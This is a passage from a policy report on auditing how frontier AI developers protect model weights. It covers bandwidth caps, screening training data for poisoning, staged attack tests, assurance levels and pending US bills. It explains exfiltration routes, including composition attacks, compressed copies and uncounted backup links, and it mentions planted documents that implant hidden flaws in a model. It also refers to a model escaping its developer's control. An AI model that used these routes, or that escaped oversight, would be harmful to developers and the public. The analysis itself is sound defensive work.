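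The draft's software control bans interactive coding in an enclave, so researchers couldn't type commands directly into a machine that holds the weights. Experiments, including those written by AI models, would run on confined machines in the wider network. An assessor could check the ban in minutes, but checking that the approved code is safe is much harder. The draft warns of "composition attacks", in which an intruder runs several approved operations in an order that smuggles data out. Every operation would have a valid signature, so comparing programs with the approved list wouldn't reveal the attack.

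### Screening that nobody can do reliably

The screening control is meant to stop attackers from corrupting a model through its training data or other inputs. A state might plant documents on the internet that give a model a hidden flaw when a developer trains on them, or hide instructions in code that the model will review. The draft names these threats, but it describes reliable detection as an open research problem and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and it tells companies to invest in research.

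An assessor could still use ordinary yes-or-no checks on the process around the detector. All outside data must first go to a physically separate staging area and stay there until screening is complete. The company must quarantine whatever the detector flags and have people review all of it or a sample. It must also record which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can repeat the screening when detectors improve.

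None of this tells the assessor what got through. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks, and an attacker makes 100 attempts that each have an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A capable attacker would probably do better, because they could test material against similar detectors before using it. The human reviewers might not help, because under this control they see only what the detector has flagged or couldn't process. The draft also doesn't set a minimum detection rate, and each company chooses its own threshold, balancing missed attacks against false alarms.

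It would be misleading to record a pass for this control in the same way as for the encryption devices. A regulator could instead require the staging area and the records, and have each developer report its detection rate on a shared set of secret samples. The regulator could then compare developers without implying that any had solved the problem.

### How long would a bandwidth cap delay a thief?

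The limit on outbound data is the draft's last line of defence, meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the thief. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also recommends limiting how fast anyone, including company insiders, can read weights. However, the draft gives no figure for its limit and lists the right threshold as an open question.

To take an illustrative case, suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the cap is 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second. Copying them out takes

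8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days.

Small changes in the setup make a large difference:

| Setup | Time to copy out the model |
|---|---|
| One link, capped at 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| The same link, capped at 1 mega*byte* per second by mistake | 12 days |
| The thief takes a version compressed to a quarter of the size | 23 days |
| Four links, each with its own 1-megabit cap | 23 days |
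| The compressed version, through all four links | 6 days |
| An uncapped 10-gigabit backup link that nobody counted | 13 minutes |
| One capped link, with the thief using a tenth of the capacity to avoid notice | 2.5 years |

Compression is a realistic concern because companies often store each number in a model with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the size to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. A thief might struggle to compress the weights in an enclave that runs only approved code, but the developer may already keep a compressed copy there for its own use. The assessor should therefore base the calculation on the smallest copy worth stealing.

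The uncounted backup link is the worst case and the easiest to miss. An assessor who tests only the official link will measure 1 megabit per second and record a pass. To catch the mistake, the assessor has to trace every cable that leaves the enclave, including those for backups, maintenance and monitoring. The assessor also has to check drives, because the draft lets a company carry larger transfers out on encrypted physical media, and a single drive can hold the whole model. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but doesn't define them.

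Even with the boundary drawn correctly, 93 days isn't long for the attackers that SL5 is about, who may spend years on one operation. The cap would give the company time to notice them, which is valuable. But to prevent theft that nobody notices, it has to keep the thief busy until the model is no longer worth stealing. If that takes two years, and the thief has a version compressed to 250 gigabytes, the cap has to be about

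2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 32,000 bits per second.

That is roughly 650 words of plain text a second for everything the enclave sends out. It might be enough for a small team, but a company with thousands of AI agents doing research would find it restrictive. The draft suggests ways to send less data out, such as stripping out a model's intermediate reasoning, summarising results before they leave, and moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out, and calls for other controls where they aren't.

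The cap protects the weights much better than it protects the outputs. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave can still release about 10.8 gigabytes a day, or well over a billion words. A thief who obtained all that text could use it to train an imitation of the model.

A government that wanted a checkable rule could specify the result and let the company decide how to achieve it. For example, it might require that the combined speed of all routes out of an enclave be too low to carry out the smallest useful copy of the weights within two years. The company would have to show its calculation, and the assessor would check the size of that copy, trace the routes and measure their speeds. Choosing the two-year period would require a judgement about how quickly models lose their value, and a regulator is better placed to make it once for everyone than each assessor is to make it separately.

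### What NIST has published so far

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026, when NIST renamed it COSIS after an executive order required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: generative models, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and security controls for developers. It includes model weights among the components the overlays will address.

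So far, NIST has released only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, from January. The two examples in NIST (2026) are a system that predicts when machines will break down and one that screens job applicants. The outline assumes that the organisation already meets the moderate SP 800-53 baseline, which would be a low starting point for a frontier developer, though NIST has said it will revisit this assumption.

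The outline includes SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration, but applies it mainly to people who query a model to extract its training data or learn how it works, rather than to theft of the weights. It sets no bandwidth limit and lets the frequency of tests depend on how sensitive the data are. It also suggests that exfiltration may matter less during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. That may be true of a model that sorts job applications, but a frontier developer's training cluster holds some of the most valuable copies of its weights.

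The overlay for developers is the most likely to deal with weight theft. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan to map SP 800-53 controls to two existing NIST guides, one on secure software practices for AI models and the other on managing misuse. The first guide already identifies which parts of a model are critical to security. But the plan depends on resources, and no draft has appeared. NIST hoped to publish its first full overlay for comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. In late October its project page still linked only to the outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

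NIST also says organisations don't have to use the overlays. A government could require them, but it shouldn't assume that the finished documents will contain fixed values for protecting weights.

### Measures that no standard describes

Standards other than NIST's have gaps too. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared the 126 measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with SP 800-53, the payment card standard PCI DSS and three other sets of security guidance. They found several important measures that none of these documents describes explicitly. The table lists some of them. The right-hand column is the author's judgement and isn't part of the RAND comparison.

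| Measure without an explicit standard | Could a future standard make it checkable? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights | Largely, by specifying what to record and what should trigger an alert |
| Confidential computing for model weights | Largely, once suitable chips exist and can prove which code they are running |
| Regular automated attempts to extract the weights | Yes, with a fixed frequency and a record of the results |
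| Decoy systems that reveal intruders, hidden from most staff | Their presence, yes; their quality takes judgement |
| Vetting investors and others with influence over the company | Partly; the assessor can check that it happened, but not easily that it was good enough |
| Four independent layers of security | Only with a clear test of independence |
| Putting leak prevention ahead of other company goals | Hardly; the assessor could only look at past decisions |

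Existing standards also lack limits on output, including hardware limits like the draft's bandwidth cap. Mitch and colleagues recommend testing these limits in pilot projects and issuing interim guidelines, because consensus may take years. This seems sensible, since a trial could show how much bandwidth researchers need, which would be more useful than further argument about whether caps are practical.

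Some of the gaps come from the available technology rather than the drafting. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip to control it. The security claims for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. A government could write a clear requirement for a chip with full physical protection, and an assessor could check it, but developers might not be able to buy one.

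### Should the rules name the safeguard or the result?

The best argument for prescriptive requirements is that they make clear what counts as a failure. If the law caps an enclave at 32,000 bits per second and the assessor measures 40,000, the developer has failed. The draft instead calls for a limit that makes theft infeasible within "acceptable time scales", so the developer and the assessor could argue for months about whether the same enclave complies. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for contractors with classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left so little ambiguity.

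A fixed rule also makes it easier for a developer to spend money on security, since it can expect its competitors to bear the same cost. And it makes results comparable, at least for companies with similar systems. PCI DSS can be quite specific because shops, banks and payment processors all handle much the same card data. Frontier developers are similar too, in that they all keep very large files on clusters of specialised chips, though their networks and training methods differ.

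Other interviewees thought prescriptive rules were too rigid for the variety of real systems. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that contains dangerous chemicals. Requiring a perimeter fence makes little sense on an open campus, where controlling access to the building would work better. The draft SL5 standard has a similar problem because it bars direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. A developer that trains one model across several data centres would have to carry large updates between them on drives, perhaps once a day, or stop training that way. The task force admits that the rule might make such training impossible and is asking for alternatives.

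A cybersecurity expert raised the common worry that companies treat a list of controls as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they finish it. Some surely do. But flexible rules don't solve this problem if nobody checks how companies use the flexibility, as the audits of US health care organizations showed. Frontier developers have far more money and expertise than a small clinic, so they might use the flexibility better, but they also have strong commercial reasons to move fast.

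Lists go out of date, as CMMC's continued use of a 2020 document shows. Outcome-based rules don't entirely avoid this problem. The US programme for securing chemical plants set 18 broad objectives and let each plant choose how to meet them. An independent review found that the government hadn't updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. An old objective probably does less harm than an old technical rule, because a company can adopt newer methods and still meet it. But assessors still need current guidance to judge whether those methods are good enough.

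Updating a list quickly has risks too. NIST is trying out a faster process for AI standards, in which it produces rough early drafts. Mitch and colleagues warn that a rushed standard might leave out important views or lock in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best.

Outcome-based rules require someone to judge whether each company's security plan is adequate. This is a common objection to them, and it is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries. Reviewing every plan would be unworkable for the more than one million organisations under the US health privacy law, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a regulator with enough skilled staff could examine each plan closely. Its decisions would still be subjective, and developers might challenge them.

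### Allowing substitutes without weakening the rule

PCI DSS sets specific requirements, but a company that has trouble meeting one as written can use an alternative if it demonstrates that the alternative achieves the same objective. The EU's Code of Practice lets AI developers make similar substitutions.

For model weights, a developer might ask to move data between two enclaves over a new kind of encrypted link instead of on drives. It would have to show that the link carried only the intended training updates and couldn't be used to copy the weights. The assessor would face a difficult technical question about that control, but could still check the others against fixed rules. A developer might also ask for substitutes wherever a rule is expensive to follow. A regulator could limit this by approving each substitute itself, publishing the number it has approved for each developer, and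 refusing substitutes for a short list of essential controls. CMMC similarly has a few requirements that contractors can't defer.

Mitch and colleagues expect that even a strict government regime would give developers some flexibility on the toughest requirements, especially those meant to stop state attackers, because the standards are still developing. Flexibility makes sense for screening incoming data, where nobody knows which method works. The argument is less convincing for dual authorisation or signed code, which are demanding but well understood. The main gap in the draft for these controls is the lack of a minimum list of actions or a date for the next review. Letting the company fill that gap would weaken the audit for little benefit.

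A government couldn't sensibly require the whole SL5 list today. Nevo, who was first author on RAND's original report on model weights, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. He estimates that building full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Every developer would fail an audit, so the result wouldn't help a regulator tell a careful company from a careless one.

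The list could take effect in stages instead. Dual authorisation, an approved software list and regular rescreening of staff don't depend on new chips or buildings, so a law could require them soon. The draft sets the rescreening interval at 18 months for the lowest grade of staff and 13 months for the highest. Shielded buildings would need a later deadline, and chips would probably need the latest. But chip makers have to design security features in before they start manufacturing, which takes years, so a government that wanted chips with these features in use by 2029 would have to settle the requirement well before then.

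## Can an audit test resistance to attack?

An audit can include a staged attack, and the regulators of British banks and American nuclear plants have used such attacks for years. These tests are good at exposing weaknesses, but they give much weaker evidence that a determined state would fail, because no test team has a state's people, money or time.

### Attacking banks under supervision

The Bank of England and the other UK financial regulators have run a programme called CBEST since 2014. Private testers attack a bank, insurer or other important financial firm with the methods that real attackers would probably use against it. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* gives three occasions for a test: the regulators choose the firm as part of routine supervision, the firm asks for one, or an incident prompts one. A test has four phases:

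1. **Preparation (about 6 weeks).** The regulator names the services whose disruption would do serious harm, and the firm identifies the systems behind them. The firm then hires accredited specialists. Only a small "control group" of its staff knows about the test, so the security team responds as it would to a real intruder.
2. **Threat intelligence (about 10 weeks).** Specialists work out who might plausibly attack the firm and what an outsider could learn about it, such as the address of an exposed server. They write scenarios that draw on real attacks.
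3. **Attack (about 14 weeks, including planning and review).** Testers try to carry out the scenarios on the firm's live systems. If they make slow progress, the control group can give them a "leg up", meaning help to reach the next stage.
4. **Repair plan (about 4 weeks).** The firm and the regulator agree on what to fix. The regulator then follows the work for 6 to 12 months, or longer.

The whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England, and has no pass mark. At the end, the testers say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources. The firm pays the testers, but the regulator can demand their drafts as well as the final report, which makes it harder for the firm to soften the findings.

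The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led test, normally at least every three years.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 tests. The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, yet many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, login details in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. Some firms were also poor at detecting data leaving their networks, which would be a serious fault at a company guarding model weights.

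The summary reports 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as obtaining a password, so 469 isn't the number of break-ins. The summary doesn't say how many tests reached their final target.

CBEST would need some changes for frontier developers. It leaves out physical attacks, which matter more for model weights than for most banking services. Testing live systems also poses some risk. A bank's control group can halt a test that threatens its services, and a developer would want to be able to do the same during an expensive training run.

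### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests physical defences more directly. It has staged mock assaults on nuclear power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Federal law now requires these "force-on-force" exercises at least once every three years. Each plant must be able to defeat attackers who match the "design basis threat", the government's description of their characteristics, equipment and tactics. No law defines an equivalent threat for frontier AI developers.

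The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors toured the plant, studied its defensive plan and tried out attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. Mock attackers with simulated weapons tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. One team of guards tried to stop them while another protected the real plant. At two facilities that handle highly enriched uranium, the exercises also cover theft, which is the closest parallel to stealing model weights.

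Before September 2001, the mock attackers often included guards from the plant itself or other plants and state police officers. The NRC later required a force trained to NRC standards and separate from the guards being tested, but the industry has still supplied its members. When the NRC reviewed its options in 2018, the existing teams belonged to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and to two power companies.

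In 2025, the defenders were effective in 30 of the 33 exercises. In one "marginal" exercise, they stopped the attackers only after losing some of the equipment they were protecting. The other two were "ineffective". From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. All eight led to findings of "very low" security significance.

The 91% success rate applies only to attacks within the design basis threat and the rules of the exercise. Those rules are changing. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper, argued that simulations and time-outs can distort the results, and that labels such as "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. It proposed dropping the labels and letting plants help write the scenarios. It also announced plans to stop testing some tactics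 that are hard to simulate fairly, and to consider an industry-designed scoring system that would cap scenario difficulty.

The commissioners approved the larger role for plants and a new emphasis on learning from exercises. The staff had wanted two exercises per inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only one route, but the commissioners kept the number at one. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the plants will run the exercises themselves after the current cycle ends in 2028, and the agency will only observe.

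Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and warned of conflicts of interest. The NRC's staff had acknowledged that a larger role for the plants could raise doubts about independence. The complaint about artificial conditions is reasonable, but an exercise will be less informative if the company being tested runs it and the company's industry helps limit the difficulty. A regulator of frontier developers would do better to keep control of the scenarios and the choice of attackers.

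### What a failed attack proves

If testers can get a dummy copy of the weights out of a developer's network, a thief with the same skills and starting point could probably steal the real ones. A failed attempt shows only that this team didn't succeed within the test's time limit and rules.

A failed attack can still be useful evidence, depending on how likely the team was to fail anyway. Imagine 100 developers, with invented numbers:

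| What the developer could stop | Developers | Developers the test team fails to rob |
|---|---|---|
| States and criminals | 10 | 10 |
| Criminals, but not states | 40 | 38 |
| Neither | 50 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **58** |

Before the test, a randomly chosen developer had a 50% chance of being able to stop criminals and a 10% chance of being able to stop a state. Of the 58 developers that withstood the test, 48 (83%) could stop criminals, but only 10 (17%) could stop a state. The test removed most of the developers that couldn't stop criminals, but it hardly distinguished those that could stop only criminals from those that could also stop a state.

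Repeating an attack test builds confidence slowly. If the same team kept attacking the same unchanged defences, and each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the team would have to fail 59 times in a row before a regulator could be 95% confident that its chance of success was below 5%. At one test every three years, that would take more than 170 years, and the results would still not directly measure a stronger team's chance of success. Attack tests are therefore much better for finding weaknesses to fix than for certifying that none remain.

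### A few testers against a thousand specialists

The draft SL5 standard concerns RAND's strongest class of attacker (OC5), which can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. The table compares this attacker's effort with two kinds of test. The test team sizes, the four months for criminals and the three years for the state are assumptions.

| Attacker or test | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
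| Test on the CBEST timetable | 5 | 14 weeks | 70 |
| Criminal group (OC3) | 10 | 4 months | about 170 |
| Long government test | 10 | 8 months | about 350 |
| Standard operation by a leading cyber power (OC4) | 100 | 1 year | 5,200 |
| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | 1,000 | 3 years | 156,000 |

The state puts in over 2,200 times as much work as testers on the CBEST timetable, and about 450 times as much as those in the longer test. It may also have secret tools and may already have access to suppliers.

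A developer can narrow the gap by giving testers things that a state would spend months obtaining, such as network diagrams, source code or an ordinary engineer's login. If the testers then reach the weights in two weeks, the regulator knows that only the outer defences protect the weights. The developer could also switch off one layer of defence in a controlled copy of its system and see whether the others hold. This would directly test whether the layers are independent, which RAND's higher levels depend on.

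Testers can't reproduce every method a state might use. They can play the part of a bribed employee, but they can't threaten a real employee's family to see whether the employee gives in. They are also unlikely to have tampered with chips before delivery. A regulator has to judge resistance to those methods from the developer's controls and from intelligence.

### How much confidence an audit can claim

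Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They are separate from RAND's security levels, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's security is poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | Readiness, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Use of several versions of a model, some internal information, key staff | Weeks to a few months | Limited; relies heavily on what the company says | Feasible, with early pilots done | $300,000–$600,000 |
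| AAL-2 | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, staff in several departments | Months | Moderate; relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes no active deception | Expected by mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything in the company | Several years | High; would catch most concealment | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
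| AAL-4 | Full access, tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Continuous | Very high; holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They stressed that the cost estimates were very uncertain.

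An AAL-1 audit would offer little assurance about the security of model weights because it concentrates on one AI system and the auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 audit can reveal basic failures of security controls, but not problems in systems the auditors didn't sample, which could include a forgotten research cluster. Even an AAL-3 audit can't rule out that someone compromised hardware before it was delivered.

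The levels don't guarantee that anyone will try to steal the weights. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, red-teaming seems to consist mostly of probing how the models behave. A regulator that wants a test attack on the company's network should ask for one and specify the attacker to simulate, the starting point and the time allowed.

### Borrowing a government's attackers

Government teams can imitate a state attacker better than most private testers can. Mitch and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the US government offer frontier developers tests by teams from the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA or the armed forces. Some of these teams use classified intelligence about how China and Russia operate. They also have experience with the isolated networks that hold classified information, which resemble the enclaves in the draft SL5 standard.

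They can also run longer tests. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a civilian federal agency, whereas private firms typically take two to three months. A longer test gives the team time to move quietly and shows whether the defenders would notice a patient intruder.

The main obstacle is a staff shortage. Military teams already have more requests than they can easily handle, and CISA's team lost people in early 2025. Developers may also be reluctant to let the government into their networks because they worry about trade secrets, customers' privacy, disruption or closer official scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. This would build trust and improve the defences, but it wouldn't show whether the defenders could detect an attack they hadn't been told about.

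Mitch and colleagues cite no completed government test of how well a frontier developer protects its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outside testers for their networks occasionally, but a regulator can't tell from that whether the testers targeted the weights or how far they got. A government might reasonably keep the details of its own test secret, but it could still publish general lessons, as NSA and CISA did in 2023 when they described common weaknesses their teams had found in large organisations.

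### Combining control checks with attacks

Control checks and attack tests find different problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that its mock assaults, called force-on-force inspections, still reveal deficiencies at nuclear plants that have already had many inspections. But only 5 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025 came from these assaults, while 41 came from cybersecurity inspections, which the assaults don't replace.

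For a frontier developer, the control check should usually come first. An assessor can easily discover from a list of settings that half the staff lack hardware security keys, so skilled attackers shouldn't have to spend weeks finding that out. The regulator could also use the assessor's inventory of weights to determine which copies to include in the attack.

The developer could then place dummy files, as large as the real weights and under the same protection, in each type of location. One team of testers might start from outside, another with an engineer's login, and a third inside a research cluster. For every step that worked, the testers would record which control should have stopped it. After the repairs, they would try the same routes again. Between these tests, software could regularly try to extract a dummy file, a measure in RAND's benchmarks.

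The two kinds of evidence will sometimes disagree:

| | The attack succeeds | The attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The controls pass** | Treat the weakness as real, close the route and find out why the control check missed it | Accept this as decent evidence against attackers like the testers, but not against much stronger ones |
| **The controls fail** | Repair both, starting with the route the testers used | Still require the missing control, unless another safeguard demonstrably does the same job |

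A successful attack should outweigh a clean control report, because it shows a route to the weights that the report missed. The regulator should then look for the cause:

- If the testers came through a system outside the audit's scope, the scope needs to grow.
- If every control worked as written, the baseline is too weak and other developers probably have the same problem.
- If a control wasn't working and the assessor passed it, someone should recheck that assessor's other audits.

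A failed attack shouldn't excuse a missing control. The testers may never have tried the route the control protects, or they may have run out of time. If a developer has no two-person rule for copying weights, an outside team's failure to break in is very little evidence of what a dishonest administrator could do.

A developer may object that an attack succeeded only because the test's rules were unrealistic. The NRC's experience suggests that developers will often object this way and will sometimes be right. The regulator can limit these disputes by agreeing in advance which forms of help to testers are realistic. The result should stand if testers received a login that any competent spy could obtain, but if they also received the encryption keys, the test shows only what happens after an attacker has the keys.

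If developers can be fined when a test attack succeeds, they will push for an easy test. A regulator could choose not to penalize the successful attack itself, but require temporary protection at once, such as cutting off the research cluster that the testers used. It could then fine the developer for missing the deadline for a permanent repair or failing a repeat test of the same attack route.

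## Who should carry out the audits, and with what powers?

A regulator needs legal powers and skilled staff to order an attack test, set a deadline for repairs and fine a company that misses it. No US law gives any agency all these powers over how frontier developers protect their weights. Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to organise the work in their 2025 study for RAND, and members of Congress have since proposed a system of licensed private auditors.

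### RAND's four options

The study compared US security programmes for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear plants, health records, payment cards, cloud services, and contractors that hold defence or classified information. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few interviewees worked at an AI developer. The ratings in the table are informed judgements, because public data can't show which kind of programme works best. The last column reverses RAND's scale, which rated how well each option minimises the burden on industry.

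| Option | How it would check | Sanctions | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator, created by law | Model registration, a risk tier, an approved security plan, inspections, audits and government attack tests | Repair deadlines, fines, a halt to training or release, public naming | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use, through an extended FedRAMP | An impact level, a security plan, an outside audit, authorisation, monitoring and renewal | Repair plans; suspended or revoked authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
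| Certification by an industry consortium | Registration, self-assessment, an outside audit, committee review, a public register and monitoring | Repair plans, loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | No formal check | None | Low | Low | Low |

The federal regulator would concentrate on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and submit a risk report every quarter. Inspectors would visit sites, interview engineers and compare each developer's security plan with its practice. A developer might have 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days to fix a moderate one.

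In RAND's example, fines start at $100,000 for problems such as late incident reports. Fines for systemic failures start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day, and the total might be capped at 2% of annual revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion would reach the $100 million cap after 18 days. Further delay would not increase the fine, so the power to halt training would matter more.

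Even this regulator would aim only for roughly SL3 and SL4. The FedRAMP option would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. If Nevo's assessment of existing facilities is right, no developer could currently meet that requirement. RAND still gave this option a lower security rating because a developer could avoid the rules by not selling to the government, or settle for a lower tier.

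An industry consortium would know the technology well and could update its rules quickly. But it would have little power over a developer that refused to join, so it would probably keep the rules lenient enough to attract members. Voluntary cooperation with government would give developers access to government testers, threat intelligence and staff vetting, which would also be useful alongside any of the other options. But if voluntary cooperation were the only arrangement, nobody would be responsible for noticing that a developer had declined the help.

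### Overseers that lacked staff or authority

The office that enforces HIPAA, the health privacy law, is an example of an overseer with too few staff. According to Mitch and colleagues, its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. At one point it had only 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organisations under the law. A government inspector general also found in 2024 that the office's audits were too narrow to properly assess how organisations protected electronic health information.

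Sixty investigators, five for each of a dozen frontier developers, would be plenty. But it would be hard to find 60 people who understand both AI clusters and foreign intelligence services, and to keep them when developers can pay more.

Some federal agencies got tired of waiting for FedRAMP to clear its backlog and used cloud services that it hadn't authorised. If a law barred developers from releasing a model before an audit, a slow auditor would create similar pressure for exceptions.

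The body that oversees North America's power grid at first had no power to enforce its rules. The electricity industry set it up to write voluntary reliability rules after a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2003 the grid had its largest blackout, and in 2005 Congress gave the body power to penalise companies that broke the rules.

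The grid's rules became enforceable only after 40 years and two visible failures. A state that copies a model's weights may cause no visible failure, so voluntary rules for frontier developers could fail for years without creating the same pressure to replace them.

A regulator can also lose its powers when the law behind them expires, as happened with the chemical plant programme in 2023. The agency that ran it can no longer enforce its standards. A government that wants developers to invest in secure buildings over several years should avoid giving its audit law a short expiry date.

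### What Congress has proposed

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), and large developers would have had to hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that IVOs would check whether a developer had complied with the law and assess adequacy, which the Illinois audit doesn't cover. The audits would have taken place twice a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

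The sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divides the larger developers into two groups. Very large developers must undergo both kinds of check.

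| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Assessor | A competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
| Question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are its framework and practices adequate? |
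| Report | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the full report | The developer; the bill is inconsistent about officials | The Under Secretary and the developer, at the same time |

One clause gives officials a redacted copy of the yearly audit, which is inconsistent with another that tells developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Sending IVO reports to the developer and the government at the same time is a good idea, because the developer can't press for changes to the final report before the government sees it.

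The bill improves on the state laws for model weights in three ways. First, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, including for the security of nonpublic weights, which could supply the common baseline that the states lack. Second, the yearly auditor would have access to systems and staff as well as documents. Third, developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt.

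The IVO's assessment is less suited to the problem. The IVO judges whether the developer has adequately reduced "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident. These include a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The theft of weights by a foreign government seeking to save the cost of training wouldn't clearly fit the definition. An IVO could therefore approve protection that was good enough against terrorists but not against that government.

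The bill also sets no specific fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendations, although a developer can owe up to $1 million per day for each violation. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

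There may also be no IVOs at first. Developers' duty to hire one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client, or later for developers that qualify later. If no organisation earns a licence, the duty never begins.

Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a separate proposal, the American AI Security Act, on 18 September. It would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to find out whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. As Mills describes it, the NSA would examine the models' capabilities rather than the developers' security.

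Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no bill text by mid-September.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

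Much of the opposition to the June draft concerned its three-year block on state laws about AI development. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that its block on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

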